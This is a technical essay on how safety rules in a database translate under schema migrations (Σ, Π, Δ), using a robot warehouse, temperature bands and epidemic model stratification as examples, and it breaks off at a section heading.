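h(r).at = h(r.at) = h(p.at) = h(p).at

so h(r) and h(p) also share a cell. The same calculation works for any pattern.

The unit I → ΔΣI is a homomorphism, so every pattern φ in I is also in ΔΣI. By the satisfaction condition, ΣI then contains F(φ):

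I contains φ ⇒ ΔΣI contains φ ⇒ ΣI contains F(φ)

The converse is false. ΣI contains place-sharing, which is the translation of cell-sharing, although no robot and person shared a cell in I.

Spivak proves a more general statement, in which any instance J with a homomorphism ΣI → J can take the place of ΣI. The extra generality has a practical use. People may later resolve the placeholders that Σ created, or add rows. These edits all give homomorphisms out of ΣI, so a pattern that was in the old data is still there, in translated form, after any number of them. (Certain answers in relational database theory rest on a similar fact.)

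For a rule that forbids a pattern, we use the contrapositive of the implication. If the translated hazard is absent after Σ, the original hazard was absent before. The translated rule therefore passes the soundness test if we take ΣI to describe the same situation as I, although it raises a false alarm for r1 and p1. If we delete rows after Σ, the guarantee no longer holds, because those rows may have been the evidence of the hazard.

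### Π: absences survive, patterns may not

Spivak shows that each table of ΠI is the set of results of a query on I, but adds that this does not relate queries on I to queries on ΠI. The counit ΔΠI → I relates them in one direction. Suppose that ΠI contains F(φ), where φ is a pattern. By the satisfaction condition, ΔΠI contains φ, and the counit carries the match into I:

ΠI contains F(φ) ⇒ ΔΠI contains φ ⇒ I contains φ

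So if the old data did not contain a hazard, ΠI does not contain its translation, and the migrated data are still safe. The argument also works for any instance J with a homomorphism J → ΠI, because the adjunction turns that map into a homomorphism ΔJ → I. In particular, the manager can delete rows from ΠI without creating a translated hazard, but adding rows could create one.

Both theorems apply to the warehouse:

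| Pattern in the old schema | Old data | Its translation after Σ | Its translation after Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-sharing | absent | present | absent |
| Zone-sharing | present | present | absent |

Each row of the table forces one of the results. r1 and p1 share a zone, so Σ must put some robot and some person in the same place. No robot shares a cell with a person, so Π must keep every robot apart from every person. A reader can fill in the last two columns from the old data and the mapping, without computing a colimit or a limit.

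The second row also shows that checking a translated rule after Π can miss a real hazard. If the original rule had been "no robot shares a zone with a person", the old data would have violated it, but the translated rule would still hold after Π.

The same problem can arise when tables are merged. Suppose the warehouse records robots in two tables, one for camera sightings and one for floor-sensor readings, each with a column that points to a cell. The manager merges them into one table, Robot, and leaves Person and Cell unchanged. The camera has detected robots at c2 and c3, the floor sensor has detected a robot only at c3, and p1 is standing at c2. Π pairs sightings with readings at the same cell, so the new table has one robot, at c3. The robot next to p1 is lost because only the camera detected it. Σ keeps all three records, including the one at c2, but lists the robot at c3 twice.

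For rules that forbid a pattern, Π is useful when the old state is already known to be safe and that verdict needs to carry over to the migrated data. Σ is useful when the check happens after the migration. For rules that *require* a pattern, the roles are reversed. If some cell must hold a fire extinguisher, for example, data that complied before Σ still comply after it, and finding a translated copy of the pattern after Π proves that the old data complied.

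### Patterns that the old schema could not express

The theorems for Σ and Π cover only sentences of the form F(φ), where φ is a sentence about the old schema. A new schema can express hazards that the old one could not, and safety under the old schema does not rule these out.

Suppose the new table Battery also covers people's headsets, through a second column from Person, and a new rule forbids a robot and a person from sharing a battery. Π violates this rule no matter how safe the old state was, because it creates only one battery, while Σ satisfies the rule by creating separate batteries.

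Neither verdict is evidence about real batteries. Σ's verdict is arguably the more misleading because it looks favorable, but once somebody replaces the placeholders with real serial numbers, two of those numbers may turn out to be the same. The guarantee about later edits doesn't rule this out, since it covers only translated patterns. Duplicates therefore need a separate check against the new data.

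### Why patterns are the dividing line

Can the results for Σ and Π be extended to richer sentences? Two examples suggest that they can't be extended very far.

- "Some cell is empty" is true in the original data, because nobody is at c4. After Σ, its translation "some place is empty" is false, because one place holds r1 and p1 and the other holds r2.
- "Every zone contains a robot" is also true in the original data. After Π, its translation "every place contains a robot" is false, because c2 and c4 have no robot.

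"Some cell is empty" implicitly uses "for every", because it means that there is a cell such that every robot and every person is somewhere else. The results for Σ do extend to sentences that use "or" as well as "there is", "and" and equations. These are called *positive existential* sentences, and each is equivalent to saying that at least one pattern on a finite list occurs. As Rossman explains in *Homomorphism Preservation Theorems* (2008), they correspond to the database queries called unions of conjunctive queries, which are reportedly the most common queries in practice.

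Within first-order logic, the guarantee for Σ cannot be extended further. It applies to every J with a homomorphism ΣI → J. If F is the identity mapping, ΣI is just I, so a sentence with this guarantee must stay true under every homomorphism I → J. According to the *homomorphism preservation theorem*, the first-order sentences preserved by every homomorphism are exactly those equivalent to positive existential ones. The theorem dates from the 1950s, and *The theory of implicit operations* (2025) credits it to Łoś, Lyndon and Tarski.

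A few more sentences stay true under Σ if nobody edits the result. One is "the database has no rows", since Σ turns an empty instance into an empty instance. This sentence is not positive existential, and it becomes false as soon as somebody adds a row.

*Relativised homomorphism preservation at the finite level* (Ham, 2015) states the theorem in a form well suited to safety rules. It concerns first-order sentences that homomorphisms preserve *backwards*, meaning that if there is a homomorphism A → B and B satisfies the sentence, so does A. Every such sentence is equivalent to a finite list of *anti-identities*, each of which rules out certain basic statements holding together. The warehouse rule is an anti-identity with a single equation, r.at = p.at. Ham's version also applies within any class of structures defined by first-order axioms. Instances of a schema form such a class, because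 such axioms can require every row to have exactly one entry in each column and the path equations to hold.

We call an instance safe if it satisfies the given rule. Let A be an instance that contains none of the patterns that all safe instances avoid. We want to show that A is safe.

1. Take any finite set of facts about the rows of A, such as "r1.at = c1". Together they form a pattern that A contains, so some safe instance must contain it as well.
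2. The *compactness theorem* of first-order logic states that a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset has one. So there is a single safe instance B that contains copies of all the facts about A at once.
3. Sending each row of A to its copy in B is a homomorphism A → B. Since B is safe and homomorphisms preserve the rule backwards, A is safe.

The rule is therefore equivalent to a possibly infinite list of forbidden patterns. Using compactness a second time reduces the list to a finite one.

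The instance B in this proof may be infinite, which is a weakness because real databases are finite. A sentence might stay true under all homomorphisms between finite instances but not under all those between infinite ones. Several related theorems do fail on finite structures, including the Łoś–Tarski theorem, which identifies the sentences that stay true when a structure is extended to a larger one.

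Rossman proved that the homomorphism preservation theorem holds for finite structures, which had been a long-standing open question. The result applies to structures that consist of relations. Columns are functions, and extending the result to functions appeared to be "a messier exercise", though Rossman expected some version to hold. Rossman (2025) gives a much simpler proof in *Equi-Rank Homomorphism Preservation Theorem on Finite Structures* and remarks that most of the paper's results extend to languages with functions.

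Path equations raise a separate difficulty, because a theorem about all finite structures can fail in a smaller class. Ham shows such a failure for finite bounded lattices, which are ordered sets with a top, a bottom and two operations that combine any two elements. Some first-order sentences about these lattices hold in the source of a homomorphism whenever they hold in the target, but are not equivalent to any finite list of forbidden patterns. Columns are simpler than lattice operations because they take one input instead of two, so the example doesn't settle the question for schemas. Ham and Jackson (2022), in *Finite model theory for pseudovarieties and universal algebra*, likewise describe Rossman's finite theorem as a result about relations.

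If someone writes a rule as a list of forbidden patterns from the start, the guarantees for Σ and Π follow from the unit and the counit, without the preservation theorem. It remains uncertain whether some other first-order rules have the same guarantees on finite instances.

Rewriting an existing rule as a list of patterns can also be impractical. Rossman's 2025 proof shows that the rewritten sentence need not nest its quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") more deeply than the original, but it may have to be far longer. Rossman's 2008 paper presents an example by Gurevich and Shelah, a sequence of sentences whose length grows exponentially. Any positive existential version of the fifth sentence has at least 65,536 quantifiers, and any such version of the sixth has at least 2^65,536.

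### A condition that first-order logic cannot express

So far, we have carried sentences from the old schema to the new one. We can also go the other way and ask what a rule on the new schema requires of the old data. With Σ, this requirement may not be expressible in first-order logic.

Suppose the robots pass emergency stop signals to each other by radio. The schema has two tables, Robot and Link, and Link has two columns that point to the robots at each end of a link. This is the schema of a graph, with robots as vertices and links as edges. If we map the whole schema to a single table with no columns, Σ returns one row for each connected component of the network, as in Fong and Spivak's email example.

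If the network has two components, a stop signal that starts in one never reaches the other. A sensible rule on the new schema is therefore "there is at most one row", or in symbols

for all x and y, x = y

This is about as simple as a first-order sentence can be, and Spivak also shows how to write it as a lifting constraint. For the old data, it means that the network has at most one component. A computer can check this by running Σ and counting rows, but no first-order sentence about robots and links expresses it.

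To see why, compare a single ring of 2m robots with two separate rings of m robots each, where each robot has one link to the next robot in its ring. The first network has one component and the second has two, so a sentence that expresses the rule must be true of the first and false of the second. We will show that any sentence that nests its quantifiers at most n deep has the same truth value in both networks when m is larger than 2^(n+1).

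The standard tool is a game with n rounds. In each round, a challenger picks a robot or a link in either network, and a responder picks one in the other network. The responder wins if, at the end, the picks in one network satisfy the same equations as the corresponding picks in the other. If the responder can always win, the two networks satisfy the same sentences with quantifiers nested up to n deep. Rossman calls this relation between structures *n-back-and-forth equivalence*.

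Since the robot where a link starts determines the link in a ring, we only need to consider picks of robots. With k rounds left, the responder ensures that any two picks at most 2^k steps apart in one network are the same number of steps apart, in the same direction, in the other. Longer distances need not match. If the challenger picks a robot close to an earlier pick, the responder copies its position relative to that pick. If the challenger picks a robot far from all earlier picks, the responder does the same in the other network, which is possible because the rings are large enough. The 2^k limit halves each round and ends at one step, which is enough to guarantee that the same equations hold.

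Any first-order sentence with quantifiers nested three deep has the same truth value in one ring of 34 robots as in two rings of 17. Deeper nesting requires larger rings, but for every first-order sentence there is some ring in which it has the same truth value as in two rings of half the size. So no first-order sentence expresses "at most one component", even if we consider only finite networks.

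The trouble comes from gluing along chains of unlimited length, which is also why Spivak and Wisnesky had to restrict Σ in their query language. Merging Cell and Zone into Place avoids this because every place that Σ creates contains exactly one zone. "No robot shares a place with a person" after Σ therefore means "no robot shares a zone with a person" before it. After Π, the same rule means "no robot shares a cell with a person" before the migration. In general, if each new row is a selection of finitely many old rows subject to finitely many equations, one can translate a first-order rule back along Π by replacing each variable with several.

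For the radio network, the manager can either use a language with recursion, which can define "reachable by some number of links", or give up exactness and keep soundness. For any fixed number k, a first-order sentence can state that every two robots are at most k links apart, and any network that satisfies it has at most one component. But with k = 3, the sentence gives a false alarm for five robots connected in a line, because the robots at the two ends are four links apart.

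## What happens to a safety predicate when a variable is split?

Suppose the manager replaces the table Robot with two tables, Arm and Cart, each with its own "at" column to Cell. The natural schema mapping G runs from the new schema to the old one. It sends Arm and Cart to Robot, both "at" columns to Robot's "at" column, and everything else to itself. Because G runs in this direction, Σ and Π turn new states into old ones, which the old safety rule already classifies.

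### Migrate back, then apply the old rule

The general recipe is to take a new state t, convert it into an old state M(t) with some migration M, and evaluate the old rule φ there:

φ′(t) = φ(M(t))

This works for any condition on whole instances that has the same truth value on isomorphic instances. The condition need not be a pattern or even a first-order sentence, so it can require, for example, that the robots' radio network be connected. Software that can run M and check φ can also check φ′ without anyone writing a new formula.

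Suppose an old state s and a new state t describe the same situation if and only if s is isomorphic to M(t). Then φ′ is exact by construction. This is close to a tautology, and all the difficulty lies in choosing M. If M(t) is not what people would have recorded under the old schema, φ′ can raise false alarms or miss real hazards.

Computer scientists have long used the same idea to check programs. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, study how to prove that a detailed specification of a system implements a more abstract one. They use a function from detailed states to abstract states, which must also take each step of the detailed system to a step of the abstract one. A rule about single states needs only the function on states, not the condition on steps.

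### One arm and one cart

Let the new data contain an arm a1 at c1, a cart k1 at c3 and the person p1 at c2. Both Σ and Π can serve as M.

To fill Robot, Σ uses the old schema's arrows into Robot. The only one is the identity, so the pairs are (Arm, identity) and (Cart, identity). No column connects Arm with Cart, so Σ merges no rows and returns two robots, a1 at c1 and k1 at c3, which is the result the manager wants.

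Π uses the arrows out of Robot, which lead to Robot itself, to Cell and to Zone. A consistent selection is therefore an arm and a cart in the same cell, together with that cell and its zone. The only candidate pair is a1 with k1, and they are in different cells, so Π returns no robots and the old rule holds vacuously.

Now let the cart drive to c2, where p1 is standing:

| Migration back | Robots, cart at c3 | Old rule | Robots, cart at c2 | Old rule |
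|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ | a1 at c1, k1 at c3 | holds | a1 at c1, k1 at c2 | violated |
| Π | none | holds | none | holds |

With Π, the recipe classifies a state as safe even though a cart and a person occupy the same cell. Π and Σ are equally valid migrations mathematically, but only Σ fits what the manager meant by the split, namely that every robot is *either* an arm *or* a cart.

Π would be a better choice than Σ if each old robot were a machine made of an arm mounted on a cart, and the new schema recorded the two parts separately. Σ would count each machine twice, while Π would reassemble it by pairing the arm with the cart in its cell. But two machines in one cell would give 2 × 2 = 4 robots, because Π would also pair each arm with the other machine's cart. The two spurious pairs would be removed if the new schema had a column from each arm to the cart that carries it, and G sent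 that column to the identity on Robot.

### Why Σ only pools the rows

Σ can merge rows and create placeholders, but it does neither here because G is a discrete op-fibration. Each of Robot's three outgoing arrows (the identity, "at", and "at, then in") has exactly one counterpart starting at Arm and exactly one starting at Cart. Spivak and Wisnesky restrict Σ to discrete op-fibrations in their query language.

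Σ is then a disjoint union. The proof uses the fact that a row of ΣI in table t comes from a row x of some table s, paired with an arrow g: G(s) → t.

1. Because G is a discrete op-fibration, exactly one arrow m starts at s and maps to g. It leads to some table s′ that G sends to t.
2. Σ glues the pair (x, g) to the row that m assigns to x in s′, paired with the identity on t. Every row of ΣI in t therefore comes from a table that G sends directly to t.
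3. Following another arrow first and then taking the counterpart of what remains leads to the same row of s′, because counterparts are unique. So no chain of gluings can connect two different rows of the tables over t.

This gives a way to rewrite the old rule in new terms without migrating anything. Replace "for every robot" with "for every arm and for every cart", and "there is a robot" with "there is an arm or there is a cart". Any equation between an arm and a cart becomes false, because Σ keeps their rows separate. By induction on how a sentence is built, the result is exact for every first-order sentence, which is far more than Σ offers along an arbitrary mapping. (The radio network lay outside this case, since many arrows there mapped to a single identity.)

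The warehouse rule becomes "no arm shares a cell with a person, and no cart shares a cell with a person". A rule that no two robots share a cell becomes three rules: one for two arms, one for two carts, and one for an arm and a cart. The third would forbid an arm from riding on a cart, so the manager should check whether the old rule was meant to cover that.

After a small change to the schema, G may no longer be an op-fibration. Suppose the old schema also has a table Task with a column to Robot. After the split, some tasks need an arm and a cart to work together, so the new Task has two columns, one to Arm and one to Cart. G must send both to the single old column. If one task involves a1 and k1, Σ glues them into one robot. A robot can be in only one cell, so Σ also glues c1 to c3, and then z1 to z2.

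Σ can hide a safety violation. Suppose every zone must have a person in it, perhaps to supervise the machines. The real floor violates this rule, because p1 is in z1 and nobody is in z2. But one joint task causes Σ to merge the two zones, and the merged zone contains p1, so the rule holds after the migration. The manager can avoid this by dropping the Task table with Δ before running Σ, since the rule does not mention tasks.

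The same detour helps when the split adds something wholly new, such as a table of trailers that carts can tow. The old schema has no suitable table for G to send Trailer to. The manager can first drop the trailers with Δ, then pool arms and carts with Σ.

### Sorting old robots into the new tables

When the change takes effect, the old data also have to move to the new schema. Δ is the only migration functor along G that moves data in that direction, and it copies Robot into both Arm and Cart. The two original robots, r1 at c1 and r2 at c3, become two arms and two carts.

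The original safety rule gives the same result after this duplication, because each copy is in the same cell as before. But other rules can give wrong results. For example, the arm r1 and the cart r1 are now both at c1, so the rule that no two robots share a cell raises a false alarm about a robot and its own copy.

The old data do not record which robots are arms, so a cleverer formula would not help. If two robots are in the same cell, swapping them leaves the old data unchanged, so those data give no basis for putting one in Arm and the other in Cart. The manager has to supply a *classifying attribute*, a column that labels each robot "arm" or "cart".

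Spivak's general construction for such labels is the *typed instance*, which is an instance together with a homomorphism to a fixed instance P. For the warehouse, let P have two rows in Robot, called arm and cart, and one row in every other table. A homomorphism to P then labels each robot as an arm or a cart. With two robots, there are 2 × 2 = 4 such homomorphisms.

Once the labels exist, rows can be sorted by filtering on them. In one of Spivak's examples, a filter selects employees who earn less than $100 by pulling the data back along the inclusion of those salaries into the set of all salaries. Similarly, pulling back along the inclusion of "arm" into the set of two labels fills the table Arm, and doing the same with "cart" fills the other table.

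For a discrete op-fibration, old data with labels contain exactly the same information as new data. Σ combines the arms and carts, the labels record where each came from, and the filter separates them again. The labels must cover every robot, so if the warehouse also owns a drone, the manager needs a third label and a third table.

### One speed becomes two

Splitting an attribute makes it harder to say what a rule about that attribute means. Suppose the old schema records a speed for each robot, and a rule limits it to 1.0 metres per second. The new schema records both the speed the controller commanded and the speed a sensor measured. Robot r1 has a commanded speed of 0.8 and a measured speed of 1.3.

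A mapping can now go from the old schema to the new one, sending "speed" to either new attribute. Δ then converts new states to old ones. The manager can check the original rule on the converted states or translate the rule and check it on the new data, and by the satisfaction condition both checks give the same result.

There is a third option if schemas can include functions on numbers. In *Algebraic Data Integration*, a schema is a system of equations over a chosen set of data types and operations, and a mapping is a translation that preserves whatever the equations prove. If "maximum" is one of the operations, "speed" can map to the maximum of the two new attributes. A second robot, r2, with a commanded speed of 1.3 and a measured speed of 0.8, shows that all three mappings differ:

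| Speed becomes | r1 (commanded 0.8, measured 1.3) | r2 (commanded 1.3, measured 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| commanded speed | 0.8, allowed | 1.3, too fast |
| measured speed | 1.3, too fast | 0.8, allowed |
| maximum of the two | 1.3, too fast | 1.3, too fast |

Each mapping gives an exact translation under a different assumption about what the old speed was. The constructions don't determine which assumption is right, so someone who knows how the old numbers were produced has to decide.

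If nobody knows which mapping is correct, one can require the old rule to hold under every plausible mapping. The combined rule is sound whichever of them is correct, but it raises more false alarms. It amounts to checking the maximum value against an upper limit and the minimum against a lower limit. Suppose robots must cross a fire door at 0.5 or faster, and one that should be moving at 0.8 is stuck at 0.3. A rule that checks the maximum passes, while the combined rule fails because the measured speed is below 0.5.

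If we instead follow the Arm-and-Cart example and use a mapping from new to old that sends both new attributes to "speed", neither pushforward gives r1 an old state on which to evaluate the rule. Π keeps only the robots whose two speeds agree, so r1 disappears. Σ keeps r1 but imposes both values on its one speed, which forces 0.8 = 1.3. *Algebraic Data Integration* allows such inconsistent instances, in which one can prove that two different constants are equal, but they do not translate into ordinary tables.

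The new data may also lack information that the old rule uses. If the old "speed" was the highest speed since the last inspection, no function of the two current speeds can reproduce it. Programmers have the same problem with refinement mappings. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017), a guide for engineers who write specifications in TLA+, explains how to add variables without changing the behaviour of the real ones. One kind, the *history variable*, records information about the past. Here it would store the highest speed since the last inspection, and "speed" would map to it.

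### Hazards that the old rule cannot express

Suppose the manager has chosen the right mapping and the translated rule is exact. It can still approve states that are plainly dangerous.

Suppose a robot has a commanded speed of 0.3 and a measured speed of 0.9. Both are below the limit, so the translated rule holds under all three mappings. But the robot is moving at three times its commanded speed, which suggests that the brakes or the controller has failed. The old schema had only one speed, so the old rule could not limit the difference between two speeds.

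The limitation applies to every rule that the recipe produces. If two new states t and u give the same old state, so that M(t) = M(u), then

φ′(t) = φ(M(t)) = φ(M(u)) = φ′(u)

If "speed" maps to the measured speed, the failing robot and a healthy one with both speeds at 0.9 give the same state in the old schema, so no choice of φ can separate them.

The first example contains such a hazard too. Suppose that an arm can reach into the next cell, a cart can't, and a wall separates the two zones. With the arm at c1, the person at c2 and the cart at c3, the arm can strike the person. If the arm and the cart swap places, nobody is in reach. Σ maps both arrangements to robots at c1 and c3, so the old rule gives the same result for both. Exactness means faithfulness to the old rule, but a variable is often split because somebody has found a distinction that the old rule ignored, so someone has to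 write the rule about reach from scratch.

### Splitting populations in epidemic models

Epidemiologists routinely split variables, a practice they call *stratification*. A model may start with one susceptible, one infected and one recovered population, and later divide each by age, region or quarantine status. *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (Libkind, Baas and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for stratification, with a software implementation.

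The models are *Petri nets*, diagrams of places and transitions. In the simplest disease model, the places are S, I and R, for susceptible, infected and recovered people. The infection transition takes one person from S and one from I and returns two to I. The recovery transition takes one person from I and returns one to R. A Petri net is an instance of a schema with four tables, for places, transitions, input arcs and output arcs. The model's variables are rows of the places table, so stratification splits rows and does not change the schema.

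The method labels these rows much as the manager labelled robots. The *type system* is a small Petri net. For infectious diseases, it has one place and three transitions: a change of infection status, a change of stratum, and an interaction between two people. A typed model is a Petri net with a homomorphism to the type system that also preserves the number of arcs at each transition.

Stratification combines two typed models, one of the disease and one of the strata. The stratified model is their *pullback*. Its places are all pairs of a disease place and a stratum place with the same type, and its transitions and arcs are paired in the same way. For example, three disease places and two quarantine strata give six places, such as "susceptible and quarantining". People in quarantine do not interact in this scheme, so the only infection transition is between people outside quarantine.

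Libkind and colleagues obtain several guarantees from the construction. The order of stratification does not matter, so dividing by region and then by quarantine status gives the same model as the reverse. Every model with this type system also conserves the total population, because each transition of the type system has as many outputs as inputs and the homomorphism preserves those numbers.

Stratification preserves conservation, which is a predicate on the model, not on a state of the epidemic. Other conditions on the model carry over because if the target of a homomorphism lacks a forbidden pattern, so does the source. Forgetting the strata is a homomorphism from the split model to the original. If the original has no transition from R to S, the split model can't have one from "recovered child" to "susceptible child", because forgetting the ages would turn it into a transition that the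 original lacks. A type system for diseases like malaria rules out transitions in which mosquitoes infect each other or humans turn into mosquitoes.

A safety rule about an epidemic is more likely to concern numbers of people, such as "at most 50 people are infected at once". To check this rule with the migrate-back recipe, we add up the infected people in all strata and compare the total with 50. But a proof that the old model never exceeds 50 does not carry over to the split model, which can behave differently.

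With 90 susceptible and 10 infected people, under the usual law of mass action, infections occur at a rate proportional to 90 × 10 = 900. If half of each group is quarantined and infections occur only outside quarantine, the rate is proportional to 45 × 5 = 225, a quarter as high. If quarantined people instead mixed with everyone at the old rate, there would be four kinds of infection, each contributing 225, and the total would again be 900. The pullback determines which infections can occur but not their rates. If the rates are higher in some strata, the total could exceed a limit that held in the old model.

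Libkind and colleagues do not carry any rule of this kind. They plan to add analyses of model behaviour to the framework, and mention checking that a model satisfies a contract as one possibility.

Later work has mostly extended the range of models. *Compositional Exploration of Combinatorial Scientific Models* (2022) stratifies whole families of models at once, for example by combining a series of disease models with models of one, two and three cities. Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023) describes software that applies pullbacks to stock-and-flow diagrams, which show quantities such as populations (stocks) and the processes that change them (flows). Users can save and reuse the simpler diagrams that go into a pullback.

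In *Compositional System Dynamics*, Li, Patterson and colleagues (2025) apply the method to more kinds of diagram and split a model of smoking into children, adults and seniors. They write that the method keeps the aggregate and stratified models consistent. The models are consistent in structure because every part of the stratified diagram is a copy of a part of the aggregate one, but their numbers would agree only if their rates were also compatible.

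They also use functorial data migration itself to turn a detailed diagram into a *causal loop diagram*, which shows only which variables influence which. The migration pools stocks, parameters and other quantities into one table of variables, much as Σ pools arms and carts. A modeller can then compare the result with a causal loop diagram from an earlier stage of the project. This comparison applies the migrate-back recipe to diagrams instead of safety rules.

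The software's documentation contains a real example of a problem similar to the warehouse's problem with Π. AlgebraicJulia's *Multiple-strain Disease Model with Vaccination* first stratifies the S, I and R model by two strains, using the type system with a single place. The strain model has three places: uninfected, strain 1 and strain 2. Since all places have the same type, the pullback contains all 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, including pairs that describe people as both infected and uninfected. According to the documentation, this "does not produce the desired result", although the pullback is correct.

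The remedy is a finer type system with separate places for uninfected and infected people. S can then pair only with "uninfected", while I and R each pair with the two strains, which leaves 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 places. A similar fault appears when travel between regions is added to a model with vaccination. Travel and vaccination both count as changes of stratum, so the pullback would contain transitions in which people do both in a single step. AlgebraicJulia solves this by adding a second type for changes of stratum. In both cases a person had to notice that the result made no sense, because the pullback was mathematically valid both before and after the repair.

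## What happens to a safety predicate when variables are merged?

After a merge, one new state can stand for several old states. The old rule may accept some of them and reject others, so somebody has to decide how to combine the results. A split avoids this problem because a migration can turn each new state into one old state, which the old rule already classifies. The options for combining results are easiest to see with plain sets of states, and they carry over to tables and rows with one complication, involving negation.

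### A strict and a lenient translation

The warehouse has a room where robots charge their batteries. A thermometer in the room reports one of six temperature bands, from 0 (coldest) to 5 (hottest), and a safety rule allows only bands 0, 1 and 2. The manager installs a new thermometer that merges the bands in pairs: A covers 0 and 1, B covers 2 and 3, and C covers 4 and 5. The new thermometer also reports "fault" when its sensor fails, which the old one could not do.

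Let g be the function that sends each old band to its new band, and let P = {0, 1, 2} be the set of safe old states. The *fibre* of a new state is the set of old states that g sends to it. The fibre of B is {2, 3}, and the fibre of "fault" is empty. There are two natural translations of P:

- strict(P) contains the new states whose fibre lies entirely in P
- lenient(P) contains the new states whose fibre has at least one member in P

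| New state | Fibre | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | safe | safe |
| B | 2, 3 | unsafe | safe |
| C | 4, 5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| fault | none | safe | unsafe |

The lenient version accepts B, although B includes the unsafe band 3. The strict version rejects B but accepts "fault", because a claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Fong and Spivak describe the same two operations with apples in buckets. Given some chosen apples, we can look for the buckets that hold at least one of them or for the buckets that hold no other apples, and empty buckets pass the second test. (If each band came with a probability, B could count as partly safe, but here every state is either safe or unsafe.)

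### Why these two translations?

Lawvere (1969), in *Adjointness in Foundations*, showed that "there is" and "for all" are the two adjoints of substitution. For a set Q of new states, write g⁻¹(Q) for its *preimage*, the set of old states that g sends into Q. Then

- lenient(P) ⊆ Q if and only if P ⊆ g⁻¹(Q)
- g⁻¹(Q) ⊆ P if and only if Q ⊆ strict(P)

In the first line, both sides mean that g sends every member of P into Q. In the second, both sides mean that the fibre of every state in Q lies in P. So the lenient version is the left adjoint of preimage and the strict version is its right adjoint, with inclusions taking the place of homomorphisms.

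The link with quantifiers is most direct when a merge drops a variable. Suppose a state records the temperature band and whether the door is open, and the new version drops the door variable. A band is strictly safe if it is safe for every door position, and leniently safe if it is safe for at least one.

Lawvere's *hyperdoctrine* assigns a category of predicates to each type and a substitution operation to each map between types, and every substitution has a left and a right adjoint. Sets, functions and subsets form one example. In another of Lawvere's examples, the types are finite categories, and a predicate on a category is a functor from it to finite sets. Substitution is Δ, and its left and right adjoints, the quantifiers, are Σ and Π. The functors that migrate data and the translations of predicates are therefore two cases of a single definition, which Lawvere published about four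 decades before Spivak's first paper on data migration.

The second adjunction also determines how few false alarms a sound translation can raise. A translation Q is sound when every old state corresponding to a state in Q is safe, that is, when g⁻¹(Q) ⊆ P. By the adjunction, this holds exactly when Q ⊆ strict(P), so strict(P) is the largest sound translation and raises the fewest false alarms. Any rule that accepts B is unsound, so every sound translation raises a false alarm on band 2.

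This still works if g is not a function. Suppose another thermometer has a band D that covers 0, 1 and the lower half of 2, and a band E that covers the upper half of 2 and all of 3. Band 2 then corresponds to both D and E. *A bifibrational reconstruction of Lawvere's presheaf hyperdoctrine* (Melliès and Zeilberger, 2016) defines quantifiers along any relation between two sets and shows that they still form adjoint pairs. Write s ~ t when old state s corresponds to new state t. The strict version contains each t whose corresponding old states are all in P. It is again the largest sound translation, and here it accepts D and rejects E.

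The manager who dropped the cells can use the same reasoning to replace the rule that no robot shares a cell with a person. An old state is now a whole instance, and Δ plays the role of g. As we saw, a sound rule must reject any state in which a robot and a person share a zone. The strict translation accepts all other states, because a robot and a person in different zones cannot be in the same cell. So the strict translation is "no robot shares a zone with a person". The lenient translation accepts every state, because the old floor could have had a separate cell for each robot and each person.

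### Combining and negating rules

Fong and Spivak prove that right adjoints preserve meets and left adjoints preserve joins. For sets of states, meets are intersections ("and") and joins are unions ("or"). A manager with ten rules that must all hold can therefore translate each one strictly and combine the results. This can fail for rules that contain "or". "Band 2 or band 3" covers the whole fibre of B, so its strict version accepts B, but the strict versions of "band 2" and "band 3" both reject it.

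The lenient version has the opposite weakness. It translates both "band 2" and "band 3" to B, so the translations can both be true at once, although no old state was in both bands.

Engineers often list hazards instead of safe states, and for hazards the lenient version is the sound one. It turns the hazards {3, 4, 5} into {B, C}, which leaves A and "fault", the same states as in strict(P). Applying the strict version to the hazards gives C and "fault", so B no longer counts as a hazard. The right translation therefore depends on whether the recorded set contains the safe states or the dangerous ones.

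### New states that are vacuously safe

The strict version passes the soundness test at "fault" because the test compares each new state with its old counterparts, and "fault" has none. The test therefore can't rule out that the sensor failed because the batteries are on fire.

A simple repair is to also require a nonempty fibre. The safe set is then {A}, which is the intersection of strict(P) and lenient(P), since a nonempty fibre that lies entirely in P has at least one member in P. Every new state, meaning one with an empty fibre, counts as unsafe until somebody examines it. This default is cautious, but it can still cause harm. If the software cuts the power in every unsafe state, a sensor fault may also stop the cooling fans.

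The repaired version is no longer a right adjoint of preimage, because a right adjoint must send the set of all old states to the set of all new states, and the repaired version sends it to {A, B, C}. The repaired version is still sound because it is a subset of the strict version. However, it loses another property of adjoints that is useful when a schema changes several times.

### Merging and splitting back

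Suppose the manager regrets the merge and reinstalls the old thermometer. If only the translated rule is still on file, the manager can translate it back by taking preimages. The strict rule {A, fault} becomes {0, 1}, so band 2 has lost its safe status. The lenient rule {A, B} becomes {0, 1, 2, 3}, which includes an unsafe band. In general,

g⁻¹(strict(P)) ⊆ P ⊆ g⁻¹(lenient(P))

These inclusions correspond to the counit and the unit for data. A second round trip through the same merge changes nothing. Fong and Spivak call the lenient round trip a *closure operator* and the strict one an *interior operator*.

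Round trips through different merges can do more damage. Suppose another thermometer pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and leaves 0 and 5 alone. We translate the rule strictly each time and then split back:

1. After the original merge, {0, 1, 2} becomes {0, 1}.
2. After the other merge, {0, 1} becomes {0}, because band 1 is now paired with band 2, which is no longer in the safe set.
3. After the original merge again, {0} becomes the empty set.

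Three sound translations have produced a rule that rejects every temperature, while the lenient version of the same sequence produces one that accepts every temperature. Storing the original rule avoids both outcomes, as long as the meanings of bands 0 to 5 haven't changed since it was written.

The translation loses no information about P if and only if P is a union of fibres. Every preimage is a union of fibres, so no other set can be recovered by pulling back to the old states. Conversely, if P is a union of fibres, the whole fibre of each state in P lies in P, so the strict version keeps that state. The strict and lenient versions then agree on all new states except those with empty fibres, and the translation is exact for every old state.

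Only 2³ = 8 of the 2⁶ = 64 possible rules about the six bands are unions of the fibres {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. But the manager can choose the merge to suit the rules. A single rule needs only two states, safe and unsafe. For several rules, the coarsest merge that preserves them all combines two old states exactly when they have the same result under every rule. Suppose a second rule allows people into the room only in bands 1, 2 and 3. The coarsest suitable merge then has four states: {0}, {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}.

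### Sound abstraction in program verification

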